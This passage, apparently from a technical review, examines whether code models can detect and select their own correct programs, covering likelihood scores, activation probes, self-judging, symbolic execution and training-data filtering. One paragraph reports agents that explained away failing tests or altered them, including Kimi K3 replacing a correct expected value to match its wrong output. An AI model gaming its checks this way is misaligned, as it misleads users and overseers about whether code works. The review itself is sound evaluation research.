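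For code, it hardly matters whether the score averages the surprise of all tokens or only the most surprising 10%. Chen and Li found that the two averages ranked programs almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.999. Using only the single most surprising token is riskier. When the score covered the model's reasoning as well as its program, this lowered the AUROC by about 0.06 compared with averaging the top 10%.

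Chen and Li's likelihood scores had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.87, well above the 0.58 to 0.76 that Bouchard and colleagues measured for sequence probability on the same benchmark. Both studies scored one program per problem, but Chen and Li used a different model and left out programs that were incomplete or had invalid syntax. They also cut off the model's reasoning when it ran long, to leave room for an answer. A model that has to write code before it has finished reasoning may give the code's tokens lower probabilities, which would make failures easier to spot. The higher figures may therefore not apply to a model that can reason for as long as it needs.

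For a developer who can generate only one program per problem, Bouchard and colleagues recommend minimum token negentropy, a score that uses more than the probability of the chosen token. It measures how evenly the model spread its probability over the leading alternatives at each position, and takes the value at the least certain position. Its AUROC on Python was 0.77 to 0.80, and it was the best token-based score in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and language.

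### Does a model repeat its mistake when checking?

A model that misunderstood a problem while writing a program may misunderstand it again while checking the program. The evidence on how much this matters for code is mixed.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Coding Triangle*, asked DeepSeek-V3 whether solutions to AtCoder contest problems were correct. Its accuracy on human-written solutions fell as the problems became harder, but its accuracy on its own solutions fell at first and then rose again on the hardest problems. The researchers interpret this rise as a sign that the model can still recognise its mistakes on problems it usually fails.

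The same pattern could have a simpler explanation. A judge that responded only to the difficulty of the problem, and not to the particular program, would accept most programs on easy problems and few on hard ones, whether or not they worked.

| Difficulty | Programs that are correct | Programs the judge accepts | Accuracy of its verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 95% | 90.5% |
| Medium | 50% | 50% | 50% |
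| Hard | 5% | 10% | 86% |

Accuracy falls and then recovers, even though the judge accepts correct and wrong programs at the same rate at every level, so its AUROC within each level would be 0.5.

Some evidence in *Coding Triangle* supports this explanation. When DeepSeek-V3 judged programs by weaker models, which could rarely solve the hardest problems, most of its correct verdicts were rejections of wrong programs. The same effect probably explains at least some of the rise on its own solutions. Isolating real error detection would require comparing how often the model accepts correct programs with how often it accepts wrong ones at the same level of difficulty.

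Zhang and colleagues also looked for shared errors directly, by comparing which tests each faulty program passed and failed. Most pairs of model-written programs had a similarity above 0.8, and pairs from the same model were even more alike, while human submissions varied more. However, two programs that each fail a different 5% of the tests also score 0.8, despite having no failures in common. The difference between models and people is better evidence of shared errors, although it could partly reflect how many tests each group failed.

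When a model wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs for its tests, its programs passed them up to 40 percentage points more often than they passed the official tests. When the inputs were randomly generated and a reference solution supplied the outputs, the gap was at most 5 points. The gap was probably larger with the model's own tests because a model that misreads a problem writes expected outputs that match its misreading, though the two sets of inputs also differed. The programs still failed some of the model's own tests, so those tests caught some errors.

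Simply seeing a faulty program can also make a model worse at checking it. In *Scoring Verifiers*, Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) asked models to write ten tests per problem, with or without a candidate solution in the prompt. GPT-4o had written the solutions, some of them deliberately wrong. Every model wrote less effective tests when it saw a solution that might be wrong, and the models tended to follow the solution even when the prompt told them not to. Most of these models were looking at another model's code, so a misunderstanding shared by writer and checker doesn't explain the result. A developer can avoid this problem by having the model write tests from the problem description alone.

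That precaution does not help if the model misreads the description both times. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, studied this problem in finite element analysis, an engineering method that divides a structure into small pieces to calculate how it deforms. AI agents wrote programs, ran their own checks and revised the code before submitting it. In 71 (28.5%) of the 249 submissions that failed an independent evaluation, the agent's checks contained the same error as the program. In one case, Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material parameter both in the program and when calculating the expected results. The program passed Kimi K3's own tests but failed four of the five independent checks.

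In another 12% of the failures, a test did expose a discrepancy, but the agent explained it away or changed the test. Kimi K3 once replaced a correct expected value with a calculation that reproduced its program's wrong output.

Checks that covered too few cases were more common than shared errors, appearing in about 73% of the failures. In 70%, the agent checked general properties, such as symmetry, that a wrong program can also satisfy. These categories overlap, and language models assigned them, with the three initial judges agreeing completely on only 104 of the 249 cases. The percentages cover only failed submissions and leave out mistakes that agents found and fixed, so they do not measure how often models miss their own errors. Being able to run and revise code raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's success rate from 32.9% to 65.9%, which suggests that agents find many of their mistakes when they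 have execution results.

A model's coding score is also a poor guide to how well it will check code, including its own, because writing good programs and writing good tests turned out to be different skills. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest programming score in the study, with 87.1% of its programs correct on a single attempt without running any code, but only 49.9% of its tests both accepted the reference program and rejected the deliberately faulty ones. GPT-5.6 Luna scored lower on programs, at 54.1%, but higher on tests, at 74.3%.

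Hamdi and colleagues also split writing and testing between two models. GPT-6 Astra wrote the programs, and Claude Fable 5.1 wrote tests from the task description and ran them without seeing the source code. The pair's estimated chance of succeeding on three attempts in a row was 88.8%, compared with 68.8% for Astra and 79.4% for Fable when each wrote a program in a single pass. Unlike the single-pass models, the pair could run and revise code, so the gain does not come from independent testing alone. The experiment also did not include one model doing both jobs in separate conversations, which would have shown how much using a different model as the tester matters.

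## Choosing among candidate programs

A random pick achieves pass@1, and the ceiling for any selector is pass@n. A simple way to compare selectors is by how much of the distance between the two they cover:

share of the gap closed = (selector's accuracy − pass@1) / (pass@n − pass@1).

Choosing among 100 Codex-S programs by average log-probability closed about 17% of the gap between picking one at random and picking a correct one whenever the set contained one. Later methods range from using scores that require no extra work to having the model predict what every program would print.

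### Scores that cost nothing extra

Ranking programs by likelihood takes almost no extra compute, because a model already computes its token probabilities while writing, but it may be nearly useless on contest problems. In *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection*, Ramesh and Huang (2026) had two open code models write eight programs for each of 150 LiveCodeBench problems. They measured the average share of hidden tests that the chosen program passed, which is more lenient than pass@1. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the first program passed 48.1% of the tests and the most likely one passed 46.3%. For Codestral-22B, the figures were 38.0% and 37.6%.

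Those differences are too small to show that choosing by likelihood does harm, but it clearly missed better programs. Choosing the program that passed the most public tests raised the scores to 67.6% and 60.1%, so the ceilings are at least that high. Even picking at random among the programs that parsed, imported and ran on a sample input worked better than choosing by likelihood. In a second experiment, with 25 tasks that required code to be both correct and secure, choosing by likelihood did worse than taking the first sample for three of the four models. Ramesh and Huang conclude that models are most confident in fluent, plausible-looking code that fails the tests.

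Self-certainty tries to get more out of the same computation. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, use the whole probability distribution at each position, not just the probability of the token the model wrote. For a program of n tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens,

self-certainty = −(1 / nV) Σᵢ Σⱼ log(V × pᵢ(j)),

where pᵢ(j) is the probability of token j at position i. This is the average distance, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, from a uniform distribution to the model's own. It is zero if the model considers every token equally likely, and it grows as the model rules tokens out.

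Self-certainty depends mostly on how little probability the model gives to the unlikely tokens. In a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give a score of 2.08, and 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10 give 0.43. But 0.49, 0.49, 0.01 and 0.01 give 1.27, even though the model is split evenly between two tokens. Real vocabularies contain many thousands of unlikely tokens, so a program could still get a high score if the model was unsure only about whether to write ">" or ">=".

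On LiveCodeBench, self-certainty beat greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, for both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The advantage grew with the number of candidates, up to 64, though for Llama it remained far below that of a perfect selector. This is hard to reconcile with the likelihood result, since Qwen2.5-Coder-32B appears in both studies, but the studies use different baselines and scores. Where Kang and colleagues report results for both likelihood and self-certainty, the difference is often small. On CRUXEval-O, which asks for the output of short Python functions, Llama-3.1-8B got 42.9% right with its first answer. Choosing among 64 answers raised this to 45.1% with likelihood and 45.8% with self-certainty, while a majority vote reached 50.4%.

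### Reading correctness from activations

A model might represent correctness internally without expressing it in its output probabilities. Ribeiro and Devanbu (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, looked for such a representation in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their method needs a few pairs of programs, one correct and one wrong, for the same task:

1. Show the model each program and record its hidden state, the list of internal numbers at a given layer, after the last token of the prompt.
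2. Subtract one hidden state from the other in each pair, then centre the differences around their average.
3. Find the direction along which the differences vary most, using principal component analysis, and use the labels to decide which end means "correct".
4. Repeat this for every layer and keep the layer that best separates correct from wrong programs in a second set of pairs.

A new program's score is the dot product of its hidden state with this direction. Fitting the direction takes a few seconds but requires labelled pairs.

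Each model then ranked ten of its own programs for each of 121 HumanEval problems. The table shows how often the top-ranked program worked. The researchers sampled the ten candidates at temperature 1 and the single program in the first column at temperature 0.2. For CodeLlama and OpenCoder, the last column gives a lower bound, based on how often the top five contained a working program.

| Model | One program | Random pick of ten | Likelihood | True/false question | Activations, HumanEval pairs | Activations, synthetic pairs | Ceiling |
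|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.7% | 38.0% | 33.9% | 33.9% | 41.3% | 41.3% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 85.1% | 64.5% | 80.2% | 26.4% | 85.1% | 85.1% | 95.9% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 41.3% | 35.5% | 39.7% | 30.6% | 35.5% | 31.4% | ≥ 57.0% |
| OpenCoder-8B | 78.5% | 76.9% | 76.0% | 63.6% | 63.6% | 80.2% | ≥ 90.9% |

For Qwen, selecting programs by activations scored more than 20 points higher than picking at random, but only matched generating a single program at low temperature. The higher temperature used to generate the candidates made them more varied but worse, and selection only made up for that loss. A study that compares a selector only with a random pick from the same candidates would not show this. Across the four models, the best version of the method beat a single low-temperature program by 6.6 points for Mistral and 1.7 for OpenCoder, tied with it for Qwen, and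 did worse for CodeLlama.

Choosing programs with the true-or-false question did worse than picking at random for all four models. For Qwen, it did so badly that wrong programs must often have scored higher than correct ones. This result may not carry over to larger models, because these four are small and the much larger ones that Bouchard and colleagues tested had a P(True) AUROC of 0.75 to 0.83 on Python.

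Accuracy also depends heavily on the choice of training pairs. With pairs from a different set of basic Python exercises, Qwen's accuracy fell to 28.1%. One possible reason is that in pairs from existing benchmarks, the correct program was the official solution and the wrong one came from a language model, so the direction could partly separate human code from model code. In the synthetic pairs, one model wrote both programs. On BigCodeBench, a set of tasks that rely on many software libraries, the synthetic pairs worked better than the benchmark's own pairs for all four models.

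Ribeiro and Devanbu used only BigCodeBench tasks that three larger models had failed, and the top-ranked program rarely worked. OpenCoder solved 11.4% of the tasks with one low-temperature program and at most 8.4% with its top pick from ten. Its top five included a working program for 21.0% of the tasks, but a user would still have to find it. Having five attempts also helps when the order is random. The average relative improvement over one program was 51.1% for the best ranking variant and 32.5% for a random order. These averages appear to cover lists of one to five programs.

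### Asking the model to choose

A model can judge candidate programs by comparing them directly when they are all in one prompt. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) included this kind of judge as a baseline. The judge was the same model that had written the programs, so the baseline directly tests self-judgement.

On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more tests, using the judge to choose among five candidates per problem raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 57.6% to 60.4%. Perfect selection would have reached 74.4%. The judge lowered gpt-oss-20b's accuracy from 82.2% to 79.9%, when perfect selection would have reached 93.9%. HumanEval+ has 164 problems, so Llama-3.1-8B solved about five more problems with the judge, and gpt-oss-20b solved about four fewer.

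Neither result was stable. With ten candidates, Llama's gain disappeared (58.9% to 58.5%), and on LiveCodeBench the judge slightly helped gpt-oss-20b with five and ten candidates. Of the seven models, only Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Phi-4-mini improved on both benchmarks at every number of candidates, by 0.4 to 3.6 points. Being among the smallest models in the study doesn't explain their gains, because the similarly small Qwen3-4B did worse with the judge in five of its six tests.

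Kang and colleagues tested a related prompt, universal self-consistency, which asks the model to pick the response most consistent with the others. On LiveCodeBench, it did worse than greedy decoding for Llama-3.1-8B but better for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They suggest that the smaller model has trouble recognising which programs agree.

### Predicting what a program will print

A more demanding kind of judgement is to work through a program on a particular input. Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, trained models to do this and then used the predictions to choose among programs. Contest problems usually come with one to four public examples, each with an input and the expected output. For each candidate, the model predicts the output on every example, and the selector returns the candidate with the most matches:

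chosen program = the s that maximises Σₜ 1[predicted output of s on inputₜ = expected outputₜ],

where 1[…] is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise. It breaks ties at random.

The model predicts only what its program will print, because the problem statement gives the expected outputs. A model that has misread the task can therefore still detect that its program prints the wrong thing. P(True) lacks this protection because the model has to rely on its own idea of the right answer.

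The researchers trained Meta's code model CWM further in two stages. They first recorded real executions of about 30 million Python functions, had another model turn the records into step-by-step explanations, and fine-tuned CWM on those explanations. They then used reinforcement learning to train it both to predict outputs and to solve contest problems. The resulting model correctly predicted the output of its own programs 80% of the time on CodeContests problems and 87% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 58% and 69% for the original CWM.

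In the paper's results section, choosing among programs by simulated execution scored 2 to 8 points higher than generating a single program, but the largest gain reported in its introduction is 5.5 points. For comparison, a version of CWM trained with reinforcement learning only to write programs solved 60.8% of CodeContests problems with one program and had a pass@10 of 76.0%. On LiveCodeBench, it solved 61.0% with one program and had a pass@10 of 69.2%.

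Checking programs against the public examples helps, even though the model sees those examples while writing, because models often submit programs that fail them. One program from the solve-only CWM passed all the public examples for 73.4% of the CodeContests problems, while at least one of ten programs did so for 87.6%. A selector can therefore improve on a single attempt by rejecting programs that fail the public examples, even without any information about the hidden tests.

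Real execution still did better than simulation. The difference was small for CWM and larger for Qwen2.5-7B, whose predictions were less accurate. When the researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B only to predict outputs, the difference shrank, so a small model seems to have trouble learning both skills.

Maimon and colleagues also had CWM repair one program repeatedly instead of choosing among several. Using its own predicted outputs as feedback, CWM raised its CodeContests score from 57.8% for the first draft to 63.2%, fixing 10.4% of the programs and breaking 5.0%. This was less accurate than choosing among ten programs, perhaps because the model kept revising one approach instead of trying others. When Qwen3-32B followed the same procedure without the special training, its LiveCodeBench score fell from 58.6% to 38.5%. The researchers observed that the untrained models struggled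 to predict outputs and ignored the feedback.

### Training a model to rank its own programs

Jiao and colleagues trained a model directly to judge its own programs. Their method, DuST (dual self-training), turns the task of ranking four of those programs into training data.

The researchers took about 10,000 contest problems, had the model write 64 programs for each, and ran all the programs against tests. They divided the programs into groups of four and kept the roughly 37,000 groups that had both correct and wrong programs. During reinforcement learning, the model read a group, reasoned about it and ranked its programs. The reward was the share of correct–wrong pairs in which the model ranked the correct program higher, which is the AUROC within the group.

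The model was never rewarded for writing correct programs, but it became better at writing them. The table separates the effect of better writing from the effect of better ranking on recent LiveCodeBench problems. In the middle column, the trained model ranks programs written by the untrained one.

| Model | Before: one program | Before: choosing among four | Trained judge, untrained writer | After: one program | After: choosing among four |
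|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 65.4% | 68.7% | 70.4% | 68.5% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 41.1% | 43.1% | 45.2% | 42.5% | 47.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 62.7% | 65.2% | 68.6% | 65.0% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 45.8% | 55.0% | 58.8% | 49.1% | 59.4% |

For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, better judging accounts for 1.7 points of the 3.9-point gain, and better program writing accounts for the other 2.2. For GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B-Thinking, most of the gain came from better judging. The best possible score from choosing among four programs by the untrained model is at least the figure in the middle column, so Qwen3-30B-Thinking's original ranking fell at least 1.7 points short of it. The untrained Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 45.8% with one program in one measurement and 47.0% in another, so small differences in the table call for some caution.

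After training, a single program from Qwen3-30B-Thinking was about as good as the best of four had been before, so reaching similar accuracy no longer required generating three more programs and ranking them for each problem. The improvement came almost entirely from harder problems. With four programs to choose from, accuracy rose from 73.7% to 82.3% on medium problems and from 47.5% to 52.5% on hard ones, while easy problems were already at 100%.

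Jiao and colleagues suggest that learning to rank programs teaches the model to notice edge cases and common bugs, and that this knowledge also improves the programs it writes. To test whether any training on rankings would have this effect, they fine-tuned the model on correct rankings from a larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking. Its judgement improved, and its accuracy when choosing among four programs reached 70.4%, but its single-program accuracy stayed at 65.4%.

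They attribute the difference to reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts at ranking. But the comparison also changes who wrote the rankings. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct rankings would have helped separate the two explanations.

The form of the reward also mattered. When the model was rewarded only for putting a correct program first, its single-program accuracy stayed at around 65% to 66%. The usual approach, rewarding the model for writing programs that pass the tests, gave 67.1% with one program and 71.4% when choosing among four, both slightly below the results for ranking. DuST needs no tests when the model is run but relies heavily on them in training, so it shows what a model can learn from an external check more than what it can judge unaided.

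### Running the programs instead

A selector can run candidate programs instead of judging them by reading the code. CodeT, a widely used method, has the model write tests, runs every candidate on them, and groups candidates that pass exactly the same tests. It favours groups that pass many tests and contain many programs. In the opening example, A and C would pass the same correct tests and form a group of two, while B and D could each end up alone. CodeT still relies on the model to work out the expected outputs, but a mistaken test does less damage when there are many others.

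Cho and colleagues compare the behaviour of candidate programs without writing tests. They first run each program on any examples in the problem statement and discard the programs that fail. For the rest, they use symbolic execution, which treats a program's inputs as unknowns and uses a solver to search for values on which two programs differ. If the solver finds none within a time limit, they treat the two programs as equivalent. They then select a program from the largest group of equivalent programs.

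In one problem, all ten candidates passed the public examples. The solver then found that for the list [0, 0, −1], one candidate returned 0 and another returned 1. Repeating this search split the candidates into four groups. The largest had seven programs, all of them correct.

The table averages the study's results over its seven models. The judge is the model that wrote the programs.

| Benchmark | Candidates | One program | Judge | CodeT | Symbolic comparison | Ceiling |
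|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 5 | 75.5% | 76.2% | 78.5% | 80.8% | 85.3% |
| HumanEval+ | 10 | 75.4% | 76.1% | 79.3% | 82.6% | 87.3% |
| HumanEval+ | 20 | 75.5% | 75.9% | 80.1% | 82.7% | 88.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | 5 | 56.6% | 56.9% | 60.5% | 63.3% | 67.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 10 | 56.5% | 56.9% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | 20 | 56.5% | 56.4% | 61.4% | 66.2% | 73.0% |

With ten candidates on HumanEval+, the judge closed 6% of the gap, CodeT 32% and symbolic comparison 60%. But about half or more of symbolic comparison's gain came from its first step, which uses the few public examples in the problem statement. When Cho and colleagues skipped that step, the method averaged 78.1% on HumanEval+ and 60.7% on LiveCodeBench, slightly below CodeT.

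Grouping by behaviour fails when many candidates share a bug. The tool also needs Python functions with typed inputs, and partly for this reason Cho and colleagues had to leave out more than half of LiveCodeBench. Where the method works, it is fairly fast. Comparing ten candidates for every HumanEval+ problem took about 21 minutes on a desktop processor, while writing CodeT's tests took about three hours on a data-centre GPU, averaged across seven models. Two of those models raised the average by taking 9 to 11 hours each, and the other five needed less than an hour.

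### Using confidence to decide which tests need more work

The hard part of writing a test is usually working out the expected output. In *Confidence-Gated Transductive Test Generation for Code Reranking*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) use a model's confidence to decide how much effort to spend on finding it. Llama-3.1-8B writes several general solutions to the problem, and the software runs them on a test input and takes the most common output. Confidence is the share of programs that produce this output. If it is at least 0.8, the method accepts the output. Otherwise, the model writes new programs for that input alone, and the method uses their most common output.

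For example, one problem was to compute Eulerian numbers, which count certain arrangements of a list. For the input (0, 10), the general programs gave 1, but the correct answer is 0. The programs written for that input handled the special case and gave 0. Another problem was to divide two numbers and round down. For 10 and −2, the general programs all gave the right answer, while the specialised one added a stray minus sign. Because the general programs agreed, the method did not switch to the wrong answer.

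The researchers used the finished tests to rank five ready-made programs per problem on two benchmarks created by Ficek and colleagues. The table shows how often the best program came first. If the five programs differ in quality, a random ranking would put the best one first about 20% of the time, and a perfect ranking would do so 100% of the time.

| How the model finds the expected output | HumanEval-R+ | MBPP-R+ | Cost per problem |
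|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in words, once | 42.5% | 42.0% | $0.060 |
| General programs | 59.8% | 59.8% | $0.058 |
| Programs for each input | 63.1% | 58.5% | $0.077 |
| General programs, with specialised ones when confidence is low | 62.5% | 61.6% | $0.065 |

The gate kept most of the benefit of specialised programs on HumanEval-R+, avoided their loss on MBPP-R+, and cost about 16% less. However, the gains over general programs alone were only 2 to 3 points, and the study covered one model. Running code made a much larger difference, as the same model did far better when it wrote and executed programs than when it reasoned its way to an output.

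The experiment does not test self-selection, since Llama did not write the five programs. But it suggests a more modest use for a confidence score: choosing which procedure handles each test input. If a score is wrong, one input goes to the wrong procedure, and the other tests can still identify the right program.

### Where self-judgement is worth using

If a problem comes with examples and the code is safe to run, the first step should be to run the candidates on those examples. In Ramesh and Huang's experiment, choosing by public tests raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 20 points. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the test pass rate alone reached 67.6%, while their full method, which added two measures of code structure and a language model's rating of code quality, reached 65.6%. The model that rated the code was not the one that wrote it, so a shared misunderstanding can't fully explain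 this result. Once the broken programs were gone, the remaining programs' scores were usually too close together to improve the choice.

Self-judgement is easier to justify when there are no tests and the model can reason at length. The models in Jiao and colleagues' study gained 2 to 9 points by ranking four of their own programs, before any special training. The judges in Cho and colleagues' study gained less than one point on average with five programs. The studies used different models, problems and prompts, and one asked for a full ranking while the other asked for a single choice, so it is unclear which difference matters most. Developers would have to measure the gain for the model they use, ideally by comparing the selected program with a single program generated at low temperature.

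Simulation may also be useful for programs that take a long time to run. Maimon and colleagues give the example of machine-learning tasks that can take up to nine hours. Their experiments, though, cover short contest programs. They also note that heavy arithmetic is hard to simulate, so simulation may be most difficult for the programs where it would save the most time.

### What more candidates do

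Sampling more programs raises the ceiling but doesn't help a weak selector. In the seven-model comparison, going from five candidates to twenty raised the ceiling on HumanEval+ by 3.4 points. The judge's gain over a single program fell from 0.8 points to 0.4 on HumanEval+ and disappeared on LiveCodeBench. CodeT's gain on HumanEval+ grew from 3.1 points to 4.6. Symbolic comparison closed a fairly steady 55% to 62% of the gap to the ceiling across both benchmarks, so its gain grew as the ceiling rose.

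The difference comes partly from how the methods use additional programs. CodeT and symbolic comparison gain more evidence about which behaviour is common, while a judge that reads every candidate in one prompt has a longer prompt to read and a larger number of plausible wrong answers to reject. In Kang and colleagues' experiments on predicting program output, accuracy fell from 43.8% with 8 candidates to 41.3% with 64 when Llama-3.1-8B was asked to pick the most consistent answer. Majority voting over the same numbers of candidates improved from 47.6% to 50.4%. On some other tasks, the candidates often no longer fitted in the prompt.

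Scoring each candidate separately avoids the long prompt, but a few bad answers with very high scores can greatly reduce accuracy. This risk grows with the number of candidates, because selection depends more on the highest scores. On a set of mathematics problems, Kang and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 20.4% with 8 candidates to 18.3% with 32 when they selected by likelihood, but rose from 20.9% to 22.0% when they selected by self-certainty. Likelihood tends to favour outputs that repeat themselves and never reach an answer, and a larger sample is more likely to contain one. For any score, accuracy on a given problem levels off at the share of correct answers among the candidates with the very highest scores, so past a certain point, improving the score helps more than adding candidates.

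## Filtering programs for one round of training

DuST trained models on rankings of programs, but a filter usually selects which programs to train on. A filter's contribution is easy to misjudge because filtering changes more than the share of correct programs.

### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose a model writes one program for each of 10,000 problems, and a filter keeps 3,000 of the programs. After training on those 3,000, the model solves more benchmark problems than before. Four comparisons help explain why.

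| Compare the filtered run with | A gain then suggests that |
|---|---|
| The model before training | the whole procedure helped, for whatever reason |
| The same training on all 10,000 programs | dropping programs helped |
| The same training on a random 3,000 | the filter chose better examples than chance |
| The same training on random programs for the problems the filter kept | the score picked better programs, not just easier problems |

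The random subset matters because fewer examples usually mean fewer training steps. If training on its own programs harms a model, training on any 3,000 of them will probably do less harm than training on all 10,000, so even a useless filter could look good compared with the unfiltered run.

The last comparison is for scores that mostly reflect difficulty, since keeping programs for easy problems raises purity on its own.

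### Dropping problems on which the programs disagree

Zhang and colleagues at Nanjing University designed ConSelf, a method for developers who have problem descriptions and test inputs but no expected outputs. Without expected outputs, software can run a program on the test inputs but can't check whether the results are right. The researchers used 19,764 Python problems from the TACO collection and left out the reference solutions and expected outputs.

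For each problem, the model first writes three observations, such as a key definition or a likely pitfall. It then writes five programs guided by each observation, at temperature 1, which gives 15 candidates. ConSelf runs them on the test inputs, discards any that fail on every input, and skips the problem if fewer than three programs remain. It puts two remaining programs in the same group if their outputs match on every input. The problem's code semantic entropy is H = −Σ P(C) log P(C), where P(C) is the share of the remaining programs in group C. Bouchard and colleagues' functional entropy uses the same formula, but it finds the groups by asking a model whether the programs behave alike instead of running them.

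ConSelf rescales the entropies across the data set to run from 0 to 1. It keeps a problem if its rescaled entropy is above 0 and below a cut-off, which was 0.3 for CodeLlama-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and 0.55 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The examples below assume that all 15 programs run and that the entropies in the data set range from 0 to log 15.

| Sizes of the groups | Entropy | Rescaled | Kept at 0.3? | Kept at 0.55? |
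|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| 12, 2, 1 | 0.63 | 0.23 | Yes | Yes |
| 6, 4, 3, 1, 1 | 1.40 | 0.52 | No | Yes |
| 15 groups of one | 2.71 | 1.00 | No | No |

If all the programs behave alike, the model either solves the problem every time or makes the same mistake every time, so there is no contrast to learn from. If all 15 behave differently, at most one is correct, and agreement can't be used to identify it. Like other measures of agreement, the entropy can't be used to detect a shared bug, so the filter would keep the problem in the second row even if the 12 programs all had the same bug.

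ConSelf then needs a better and a worse program for each remaining problem. It gives every program a consensus score, R. For each test input, it finds the share of valid outputs that match the program's own, and R is the average of these shares. The program with the highest R becomes the preferred one, and ConSelf pairs it with up to three lower-scoring programs. Standard direct preference optimisation would treat all such pairs alike. ConSelf multiplies each pair's loss by the preferred program's consensus score:

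loss = −R(y₊) × log σ(β [log(π(y₊) / π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋) / π₀(y₋))]).

Here y₊ is the preferred program and y₋ the rejected one. π is the probability the model assigns to a program during training, and π₀ is the probability it assigned before training. σ(z) is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), and β is 0.1. If the groups in the table differed on every input, pairs from the second row would have a weight of 0.8 and pairs from the third row 0.4.

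The researchers averaged scores on five benchmarks: HumanEval, MBPP (a set of basic Python exercises), stricter versions of both, and LiveCodeBench. ConSelf raised the average by 1.1 points for CodeLlama, 1.7 for DeepSeek-Coder and 2.8 for Qwen2.5-Coder. Most of the benefit came from dropping problems. Training on all the problems with the weighted loss gave averages 1.8 to 2.2 points lower than the full method, while keeping the filter but removing the weights lowered the average by only 0.8 to 1.0 points.

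Purer training data did not always produce a better model. For DeepSeek-Coder, the researchers used the expected outputs to count the pairs in which the preferred program worked and the rejected one didn't. As they tightened the cut-off from 1.0 to 0.1, the share of such pairs rose from about 15% to more than 60%, but their number fell. The trained model was most accurate at a cut-off of 0.3. The researchers chose the cut-offs for the main results on a separate set of TACO problems. This presumably required expected outputs, so the method may still partly depend on them.

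### Likelihood as the filter

The filter left DeepSeek-Coder with 6,372 training pairs, while ordinary preference training on all the problems used 46,734. Some of ConSelf's advantage could therefore come from training on fewer pairs. To check, Zhang and colleagues used other measures of uncertainty to select training sets of the same size, and trained on them with the same weighted loss. The table gives the average of the five scores.

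| Training data | CodeLlama-7B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 34.52 | 61.58 | 71.56 |
| All problems | 33.89 | 61.02 | 72.25 |
| Filtered by negative log-likelihood | 31.95 | 60.62 | 72.85 |
| Filtered by token-level entropy | 32.18 | 60.44 | 72.90 |
| Filtered by grouping programs as text | 33.65 | 61.75 | 72.20 |
| Filtered by code semantic entropy | 35.66 | 63.26 | 74.39 |

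Filtering by code semantic entropy beat the next-best filter by 1.5 to 2.0 points on every model, and the size of the training set can't explain the difference. Filtering by likelihood made CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder worse than they were before training. It improved Qwen2.5-Coder by 1.3 points, but training on all the problems produced more than half of that gain.

These results fit how well likelihood tracked success. Negative log-likelihood is high when the model assigns its programs a low probability, so it should correlate negatively with the pass rate. The correlation was 0.08 for CodeLlama, which has the wrong sign, −0.05 for DeepSeek-Coder and −0.35 for Qwen2.5-Coder. The correlations for code semantic entropy were −0.33, −0.71 and −0.72, respectively. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but a filter can hardly find suitable problems using a score unrelated to the pass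 rate.

The comparison doesn't include a random subset of the same size, so it is unclear whether random selection would have done as badly for CodeLlama as the likelihood filter did.

All these measures filter problems rather than individual programs, and none of them is P(True). The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a model can select its own correct programs for training by judging them. Code semantic entropy also depends on running the programs, so its success is better evidence that execution is useful than that self-judgement is.

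### Choosing a description for each program

An older experiment used a score much closer to P(True), but mainly to choose descriptions of programs. In *InverseCoder*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024) started with a model fine-tuned on about 110,000 instruction-response pairs from GPT-4. They extracted the code from the responses, and for each piece of code the model wrote ten instructions that the code might answer. They then asked the model whether the code was a correct answer to each instruction and computed P(YES), the probability of "YES" renormalised over "YES" and "NO". They added the highest-scoring instruction for each piece of code to the training data, which gave 90,363 new pairs. They then trained a fresh copy of the base model on the new pairs, followed by the original ones.

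This is best-of-10 selection used to construct training data. A wrong choice is less harmful than usual because GPT-4 wrote the code, so the mistake pairs the code with the wrong description but adds no bugs to it.

Wu and colleagues generated instructions from code because their models seemed better at describing code than at writing it. On the stricter version of MBPP, one model wrote working code for 62.4% of the task descriptions. When the same model described correct code and GPT-4 wrote programs from those descriptions, 74.3% of the programs worked. GPT-4 may have filled gaps in vague descriptions, which would make the second figure too high.

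They used CodeLlama-7B to compare P(YES) with other ways of choosing among the ten instructions. One of these was perplexity, the inverse of the length-normalised probability of the code given the instruction.

| How the instruction is chosen | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 72.6% | 68.3% |
| Grade from 1 to 5, written by the model | 73.8% | 69.5% |
| Lowest perplexity | 70.1% | 67.7% |
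| Highest perplexity | 70.7% | 67.7% |
| P(YES) | 76.2% | 72.0% |

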